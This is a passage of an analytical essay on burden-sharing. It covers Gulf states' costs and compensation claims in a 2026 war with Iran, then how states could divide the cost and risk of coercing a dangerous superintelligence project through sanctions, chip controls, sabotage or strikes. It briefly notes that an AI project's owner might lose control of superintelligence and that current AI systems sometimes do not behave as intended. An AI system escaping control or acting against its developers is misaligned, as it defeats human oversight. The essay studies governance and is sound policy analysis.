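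The Gulf states then suffered much of Iran's retaliation. By the end of March, Iran had launched more than 2,300 missile and drone attacks on the United Arab Emirates. In November, Jasem Albudaiwi, secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council, told the UN Security Council that Iran had fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf states since the war began (Kossaify, 2026, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*). The war shut the Gulf states' main export route and damaged the Emirates' reputation as a safe place for business and tourism. American warships later escorted vessels near the Strait, but this only partly restored the safe passage they had enjoyed before the war.

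The Gulf states also contributed to the American effort by hosting bases from which the United States struck Iran, although they had not joined the offensive by the end of March. Their air defences were also in action, and at one point Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American fighters. The bases were in effect support in kind, which counted towards the allied share in 1991, but nobody has published a value for them this time.

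The best evidence for Trump's claim is what some Gulf governments said in private. At the end of March, American, Gulf and Israeli officials told Madhani and colleagues that Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain did not want the war to stop until Iran's leadership or behaviour had changed significantly. One Gulf diplomat said the Emirates were pushing hard for a ground invasion and that Kuwait and Bahrain also favoured one. Oman and Qatar preferred diplomacy. Governments that ask another country to keep fighting on their behalf can hardly deny a stake in the result.

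But their requests that the United States finish the war don't show that they had wanted it to start one. Iran was already attacking them by then, and they may have thought a half-beaten Iran more dangerous than either a defeated Iran or the Iran they had lived beside before the war. At most, the requests support a claim for the cost of fighting on after March, when much of the most expensive phase was already over.

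Their enthusiasm did not last. In May Trump said he had put off new strikes at the request of the leaders of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Iran Strike Called Off After Gulf Allies Appealed* (2026) reported that Gulf allies were now pushing for a deal. In September *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) described governments that feared both being drawn deeper into the war and losing American protection.

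### Rival claims for compensation

At the Security Council on 13 November, Albudaiwi demanded on behalf of the Gulf states that Iran pay full compensation for the damage from its attacks, and he said that any future agreement with Iran must address Gulf security (Massoud, 2026, *GCC demands Iran pay full compensation for attacks on Gulf states*).

Iran refused two days later. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that countries which had let the "aggressors" use their territory could not claim reparations. Xinhua's *Iran rejects Gulf states' compensation demands* (2026) reports that he cited General Assembly resolution 3314, which defines aggression, and said that Iran itself was owed reparations and had been documenting its losses. He also said that Iran had attacked only American bases and assets. Madhani and colleagues report that Iranian attacks also hit civilian targets,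 so this claim is false. His argument about the use of territory is more serious, but it depends on whether the original American and Israeli attack was unlawful, which the United States and Israel deny.

In June, *US eyes Iranian assets for Gulf allies' reconstruction, source says* (Arab News, 2026) cited a source who said the American government would try to redirect Iranian assets to Gulf states for repairs after any future Iranian attacks. The source said it would also consider doing so for earlier damage, and that a Treasury team was assessing the costs. A month later Trump was asking the same states to pay the United States. The two plans are compatible in principle, but together they could send Iranian money to the Gulf states for repairs and Gulf money to Washington.

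A Security Council ruling would make Iranian assets much easier to seize, as it did with Iraqi assets in the 1990s. But Iran has not accepted liability, and Russia or China could veto a similar resolution against it. The United States could veto any resolution in Iran's favour. Both claims will most likely become bargaining points in a settlement, though this is also an inference.

### How 2026 differs from 1991

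| | Gulf War, 1991 | Iran war, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent beforehand | Saudi Arabia asked for American troops | Gulf states say Washington did not inform them |
| UN authority | The Security Council authorised force | No authorisation |
| Aim | Get Iraq out of Kuwait | Weaken Iran, with disagreement about how far |
| Who attacked first | Iraq invaded Kuwait | The United States and Israel attacked Iran, which then attacked Gulf states |
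| First request for money | Four months before the coalition attacked | A month after the war began |

Who attacked first probably matters most. In 1991 Kuwait and Saudi Arabia faced the danger before the Americans arrived. In 2026 the attacks on the Gulf states began as retaliation for a war that other governments had started. The Gulf states did need protection from Iran, as Trump argues, but the war had made that need much greater. Gulf leaders' complaints in the first weeks suggest that they see it this way, though this is an inference.

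The members of the 1991 coalition could also all describe its aim and tell when they had achieved it. In March 2026 Brendan Boyle, a Democratic congressman, complained that the Trump administration had offered "shifting reasoning" and no clear objectives (Boyle 2026). Saudi Arabia wanted any settlement to deal with Iran's nuclear programme, missiles and allied armed groups and to keep the Strait open. A government asked to pay for the whole war can reasonably ask which of these results it is paying for.

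A late request for money can succeed. Governments promised most of the money for the 1991 war around the start of the bombing, but they had already made one round of pledges and supported the coalition's aim, so American officials were asking for more under an existing arrangement. Trump has also made his demands in public, at press briefings, on social media and on television, which makes it harder for a government to agree without appearing to give in.

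Washington cannot threaten to stay out of a war it has already fought, but it still has some leverage because it can threaten to provide fewer escorts or interceptors in future. The shortage of interceptors makes that threat more believable, and the Gulf leaders' fear of losing protection suggests that it could work. But the United States has its own bases to defend in the same countries, and their governments could restrict how it uses them. If governments do pay, they may well do so under another name, such as base repairs or arms purchases, since both sides would find that less embarrassing.

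The lack of UN authority gives the Gulf states another reason to refuse to pay. In 1991 a contributor could say it was supporting a Security Council decision. In 2026 Iran already calls the states that hosted American bases accomplices in aggression. If they also paid for the attack, Iran would have a stronger argument against compensating them.

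## Dividing cost and risk in coercion against an AI project

In the Iran war, Washington asked for money only after the fighting had begun. Governments that set out to stop a dangerous AI project could easily end up asking just as late, because those who have proposed such coercion have written much more about how to threaten a project than about who would pay. An AI project here means a state's or firm's programme to build AI that other states regard as a grave danger. The usual fear is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its owner might use it to dominate every other country, or might lose control of it.

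### What people have proposed

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his view that the moratorium's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Later in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* offered a draft moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and noted that few people had tried to write a concrete one.

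The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The means range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Their chapter on deterrence does not discuss who would pay, which is understandable because they describe rivals who each act alone, with no partners to share the cost.

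*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Members would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to monitoring. If a state or firm broke the ban, members would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber operations, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware.

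The draft treaty's funding rule covers only the coalition's regular budget. The members of the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would fund that budget and decide how to split the cost, while other members would pay nothing into it. The treaty has no funding rule for Protective Actions, so a state that carried one out would presumably bear the cost itself, as a NATO member does when it sends aircraft. Much of the inspection would be funded the same way, because governments would monitor one another with their own intelligence services and inspectors.

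This could discourage small countries from joining. In a post about states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI acknowledges that monitoring would cost small members a lot relative to their economies, and that they have less intelligence infrastructure to build on. It proposes, without giving figures or a formula, that richer members help with the expense and that the founders do much of the monitoring in the early years, when most countries are still outside and the work is most expensive.

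### How much monitoring states would pay for

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the cost of monitoring more formally. In its model, two rival countries agree to hold back, but either could secretly push ahead. A country that cheats must stay hidden for *w* months to gain a decisive lead. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of *m* per month, the chance of catching the cheating in time is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>.

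Monitoring must be strong enough to deter cheating, which requires *m* to be at least ξ/*w*, where ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Each country must also prefer the monitored agreement to a race. If cooperation is worth C to a country, racing is worth R, and each unit of monitoring lowers its payoff by η, the country will accept *m* only up to (C − R)/η. A stable agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

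The country behind in the race starts with a window of 12 months and a ξ of 0.383, so deterring it takes 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, about six times as much monitoring and, in this model, six times the expense. Shortening the window from 12 months to three would quadruple both the monitoring needed for deterrence and its expense.

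Each country in the model pays for its own monitoring. A country that finds monitoring expensive, or gains little from the agreement, therefore limits how much monitoring everyone can have. A richer partner could raise that limit by paying part of that country's costs, although this is an inference from the formula. The model does not include the cost of using force, because a country caught cheating just returns to the race.

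### The burdens

Coercion against an AI project could take several forms, and each would hurt different states and firms. The last column is a judgement about who would bear the costs if governments made no other arrangement.

| Measure | Main costs | Who would probably bear them |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lost trade and counter-sanctions | The target's main trading partners |
| Chip controls | Lost sales | Chip designers and manufacturers, and their suppliers |
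| Inspection | Staff, intelligence work and the risk of leaked secrets | States with capable intelligence services, and the firms they inspect |
| Sabotage | Scarce cyber capabilities and retaliation | The few states able to do it |
| Strikes | Weapons, lives and retaliation | The attacker and the countries that host its forces |

The operating cost is the easiest to estimate, since it covers things like fuel, munitions, staff and equipment. Intelligence and cyber capabilities are harder to price. A government may spend years getting access to a rival's computer systems and lose it on first use, because the rival can then find and close the hole. Few states can do this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default if governments agree on nothing better, but concludes that they would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what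 the other was doing.

The damage from retaliation could far exceed the cost of the operation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that used only cyberattacks to sabotage an American project could therefore still risk nuclear war. The attacker also could not count on disarming its opponent first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers speculative ways of disabling an entire nuclear arsenal, such as tiny AI-guided drones that jam missile launchers. It expects that dozens of warheads might survive and that the target would probably launch them.

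Some of the losses would come from giving up AI itself. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean forgoing useful capabilities and the United States' technological lead, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. The coalition might also ban imports of AI services from countries outside it. Firms that relied on those services would have to replace them, perhaps with worse ones.

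Host states and firms could suffer even if they had no part in the dispute. A data centre in one country may belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. In March 2026, for example, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Peaceful enforcement would be expensive for owners too. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take over private chips under its constitutional power to seize property for public use, but it would have to compensate the owners. Their draft does not provide similar compensation for a foreign company whose data centre a coalition destroys.

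### An operation that costs $5 billion

Suppose that stopping an AI project costs $5 billion and carries a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would do $500 billion of damage to the state that acted. The expected cost of retaliation is $50 billion, which brings the total expected cost to $55 billion. A partner that paid the full $5 billion for the operation would cover one eleventh of that total. If partners paid 88 per cent of the operation's cost, as other governments did for the United States in the Gulf War, they would cover only 8 per cent of the total.

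The result depends mostly on the chance of retaliation:

| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost of retaliation | Total expected burden | Share lifted by paying the operating bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $5.5 billion | 91% |
| 1% | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| 10% | $50 billion | $55 billion | 9% |
| 20% | $100 billion | $105 billion | 5% |

Paying the operating bill would rarely change whether a state acts. At a 10 per cent chance of retaliation, it matters only to a government that values stopping the project at between $50 billion and $55 billion. A government that values it more would act anyway, and one that values it less would stay out even with the money. This assumes that governments decide by average loss, and many would be more cautious. The average of $55 billion combines a 90 per cent chance of losing $5 billion with a 10 per cent chance of losing $505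 billion, and a state's leaders might refuse to run that risk whatever a partner could pay.

Lowering the risk of retaliation would help more than paying the operating cost. If the chance of retaliation fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the expected burden would drop by $25 billion, five times the operating cost. The draft treaty could have this effect, since its members promise not to take reprisals against a justified Protective Action. But the promise would not bind a state that never joined, and a government that had already broken the ban on superintelligence might well break this promise too.

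Partners could also agree to share the cost of any damage from retaliation. If ten states split everything equally, each would have an expected burden of $5.5 billion. But if retaliation came, the other nine would each owe the victim $50 billion at a time when their own economies were probably in trouble, and some would look for reasons not to pay. Compensation would also do little for a state that had lost a city.

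*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which models how NATO members might respond to coercion over Greenland, illustrates how a coalition could grow. In its model, a state that joins *n* others pays K/(*n* + 1), where K is the total cost of enforcement. As more states join, each one's share falls, and staying out does more damage to a state's reputation. States may therefore have no incentive to join until enough others have, and an early investment by the state most affected can reduce the number of allies it needs.

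If an operation cost $5 billion, a state acting alone would pay all of it, while ten states splitting it equally would pay $500 million each. Losses from retaliation are not split this way, because the target chooses whom to hit. If it would always hit the same exposed member, that member's expected burden would be $50.5 billion (its $500 million share plus $50 billion in expected retaliation losses), while the other nine would still bear only $500 million each. The Gulf states that hosted American bases in 2026 faced this problem, and a country asked to provide bases for a strike on an AI project would probably remember what happened to them.

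### Cash for the state that acts

As in the 1991 Gulf War, partners could pay a state willing to carry out the operation. They would need to agree on what counted as a cost and have a way to transfer the money. Cash would be most useful for measures with a modest risk of retaliation, such as inspections or enforcing export controls, where staff and equipment are most of the expense.

Large cash contributions to sabotage are also hard to keep secret. Governments usually need parliamentary approval for them, as Japan's did in 1991, and a public vote would warn the target. A government could hide a small payment in its intelligence budget, but could hardly hide billions. If a payment became public, the target might treat the contributor as an attacker and retaliate against it too.

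### Scarce support

In the Libya operation, the scarce support was mostly American tankers, drones and targeting staff. Controls on AI chips would depend on several countries. In its post on states outside the agreement, MIRI writes that American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. Two South Korean companies and an American one dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need.

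This gives smaller countries more influence than most of them had in the wars described earlier. The Netherlands could contribute more to stopping an AI project by withholding chipmaking machines than by sending aircraft. But ASML would lose the sales, which would affect Dutch workers and taxpayers. If each state bore its own costs, the countries with the most useful controls would pay the most. A fair agreement would count lost sales as a contribution, much as American officials counted Saudi fuel in 1991. It would also need a way to estimate those losses, which companies would have an incentive to exaggerate.

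Chip controls work slowly and do nothing about chips the target already has. They may also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two chips could do after two years what once took about 18. Inspectors would then have to watch far more places, which is one reason the draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

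Intelligence would be even harder to share. During the Libya campaign, Danish officers complained about withheld intelligence, and an attack on an AI project would depend on more sensitive secrets, such as how an agency knew what a model could do. The draft treaty requires the coalition's technical body to pass everything it learns to the United States and China, but other members would largely have to trust these two governments' conclusions.

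### Side payments

The coalition could offer access to AI as a side payment. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes and giving poorer members technical help. The coalition can withhold computing access from states that stay out, but those states would still benefit from being safe from superintelligence. This makes computing access a better answer to free-riding than an appeal to fairness. The coalition would have to supervise how members used the computing, though, or it might equip the next dangerous project.

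Governments could also pay people to leave a project. MIRI wants the coalition to fund safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. This would probably cost little by military standards, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers in total. At an invented cost of $1 million per person, employing all of them for a year would cost $5 billion, the same as the operation in the example. But the programme would last as long as the ban, and researchers who believed in their work might refuse to leave.

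Buying off a government would be harder. If its leaders expect superintelligence to make them dominant, no plausible aid package would be worth more to them than finishing the project. If they are only bluffing, paying them rewards the bluff and encourages other governments to start their own projects. Side payments are more promising for countries that supply a project or provide it with electricity, because they have less to gain from its success. Even then, voters may object, as they did in Turkey in 2003.

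### Charging the target

Making an AI project pay is most realistic when it belongs to a firm in a country that wants to regulate it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay for outside inspection of their systems but not choose the inspectors. Companies would pay in advance on a sliding scale, and the scheme would have legal means to collect unpaid charges and enough money in reserve. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American non-profit that collects fees from public companies and brokers and has its budget approved by a government agency. The reasoning is that companies know most about the risks they create but may spend too little on preventing them.

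A similar levy could raise money for enforcement in advance, although law-abiding companies would then be paying to stop reckless ones. They might accept this if it protected them from competitors that ignored the rules.

Making the target pay would not work against an unwilling foreign state. Iraq paid because it had lost a war and the Security Council could tax its oil exports. China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, and neither depends on a single export that others could tax so easily. Frozen assets might provide some money, but the target could seize foreign assets in return.

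A coalition might cover its costs by taking and selling the violator's chips, since the draft treaty lets the Executive Council require a violator to give up its hardware. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, covering a $5 billion operation would take about 160,000 undamaged chips, and more if they had aged. An airstrike would destroy the chips the coalition hoped to sell, and the coalition could sell chips only to buyers it trusted with them.

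### Billing afterwards

The coalition could instead act first and ask other countries to pay later. This needs no preparation, which will appeal to governments in a hurry, but it requires the other countries to agree that the operation helped them. Abelson and Allison had an oil price to work with when they estimated what Japan owed in 1990, but if a coalition stopped an AI project in time, nobody could know what the project would have done. People who had feared extinction would think the operation worth any price, while others would see a destroyed data centre and higher prices for computing, and could say that the danger had never existed.

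The leader would have some leverage if it controlled access to advanced AI, because it could deny access to countries that refused to pay. But doing so would turn a safety measure into a way to collect debts, and support the suspicion that the leader had wanted the technology for itself. The leader would also find it almost impossible to charge for an operation that failed or provoked retaliation.

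### How this differs from Iraq and Libya

Iraq in 1991 and Libya in 2011 were weak and diplomatically isolated, but the countries most likely to run the largest AI projects are neither. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the United States and China are both the main developers of AI and the dominant powers, and describes this as an advantage because an agreement between the two could bring in their allies. But if one of them broke the agreement, the remaining coalition would face a nuclear power and would have lost one of its two leaders.

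The draft treaty has the same weakness. Its Executive Council decides by consensus, including on whether to approve a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site that the host must allow within 24 hours. As long as the Council has two members, either can block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it has broken the rules. The other could still take a Protective Action on its own evidence, but it would lack the Council's backing when it most needed partners to share the cost and the blame.

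If the United States ran the project, the target would be the country that usually leads such coalitions. Many US allies depend on it for protection, intelligence and weapons. That dependence helps explain why Japan and Germany paid in 1991, and it would give allies a reason to stay out of any coalition against Washington. China could act without them, but it would then have few wealthy partners to help pay.

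If the project belonged to a firm, its own government could usually stop it with a court order or by cutting off its electricity, for much less than $5 billion. This would be harder if the government protected the firm or secretly depended on its work. Other states would then in effect be coercing that government, and would face the same risk of retaliation as before. They might prefer to target the firm's suppliers and foreign customers, which would spread the cost to more firms.

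There may also be little time to raise money. The draft treaty gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Gulf War appeal began months before the bombing, and most of its cash still came in too late for the fighting. Secrecy makes fundraising even harder, because a coalition planning sabotage cannot openly collect pledges for it.

Defenders of MAIM think there would be more warning. Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI has no clear red lines, and a comment defending the paper replied that thousands of AI systems doing AI research without humans could be one. It argued that this research would probably take months to produce a decisive lead and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the right stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into a system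 of deterrence. A few months would be enough time to consult allies, but states probably couldn't devise a way of paying them in that time.

### Agreeing on the money early

Governments could overcome the lack of time by setting up a standing fund. Members would pay in every year on an agreed scale, and the rules would specify in advance which expenses the fund would repay. A state could then act quickly, even secretly, and later submit its costs to a group that had already accepted liability. NATO's common funding does something similar on a small scale, and the draft treaty's regular budget could be a starting point. Ten members paying $100 million each a year could build up $5 billion in five years.

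Such a fund could easily pay for inspectors, help small countries monitor their own data centres, and compensate host states for modest damage. It could not hold $500 billion to cover damage from retaliation. It would also need a rule for approving payments that gave a powerful suspect no veto, and the United States and China may not agree to such a rule. Some members might worry that having money available would make an attack more tempting, although the example suggests that a $5 billion cost would seldom be what stopped a government from attacking.

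A different reply is that governments facing superintelligence would not quarrel over money at all. Another MIRI essay compares the proposed agreement to wartime coalitions between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The Second World War cost the United States over 40 per cent of GDP at its peak, and the essay predicts that stopping superintelligence would cost far less. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same exception for all-out war. *The Closing Window* adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement on others, but warns that they might be unwilling to commit to force.

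This argument works only if governments believe the danger is that great. The MIRI essay considers a case where one of the two powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other only has doubts. The confident power would then act like Olson and Zeckhauser's large state and bear most of the burden, and the doubtful one would have good reason to let it.

### The case against coercion

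Some critics think governments should not attempt such coercion, however they divide the cost. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automatically generated summary, says that a report by the American think tank CNAS suggested strikes to stop China from building human-level AI first, and that many people criticised the idea as reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that deterrence could slow both sides down, but warns that it risks military escalation. If states learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

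Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would work for long, since a determined state could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere. The attackers might then have to repeat the $5 billion operation, risking retaliation each time. If each operation had an independent 10 per cent chance of provoking retaliation, three operations would have a 27 per cent chance of provoking it at least once.

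*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country that develops powerful AI could commit to restraint, so that others have less reason to attack it first. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are supposed to follow. This would cost far less than a war. But AI systems trained with current methods sometimes don't behave as their developers intend, and a rival would have to take the promise partly on trust.

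Scher and colleagues also want diplomacy and sanctions to come first. They keep force as a last resort because some leaders may think superintelligence is worth enduring any sanctions, and they think a ban would not deter such leaders unless it were backed by force. Holding back from force would do little to stop such a government, but that government would also be the most likely to retaliate. Partners could therefore do least to share the burden of force where it seems most necessary.
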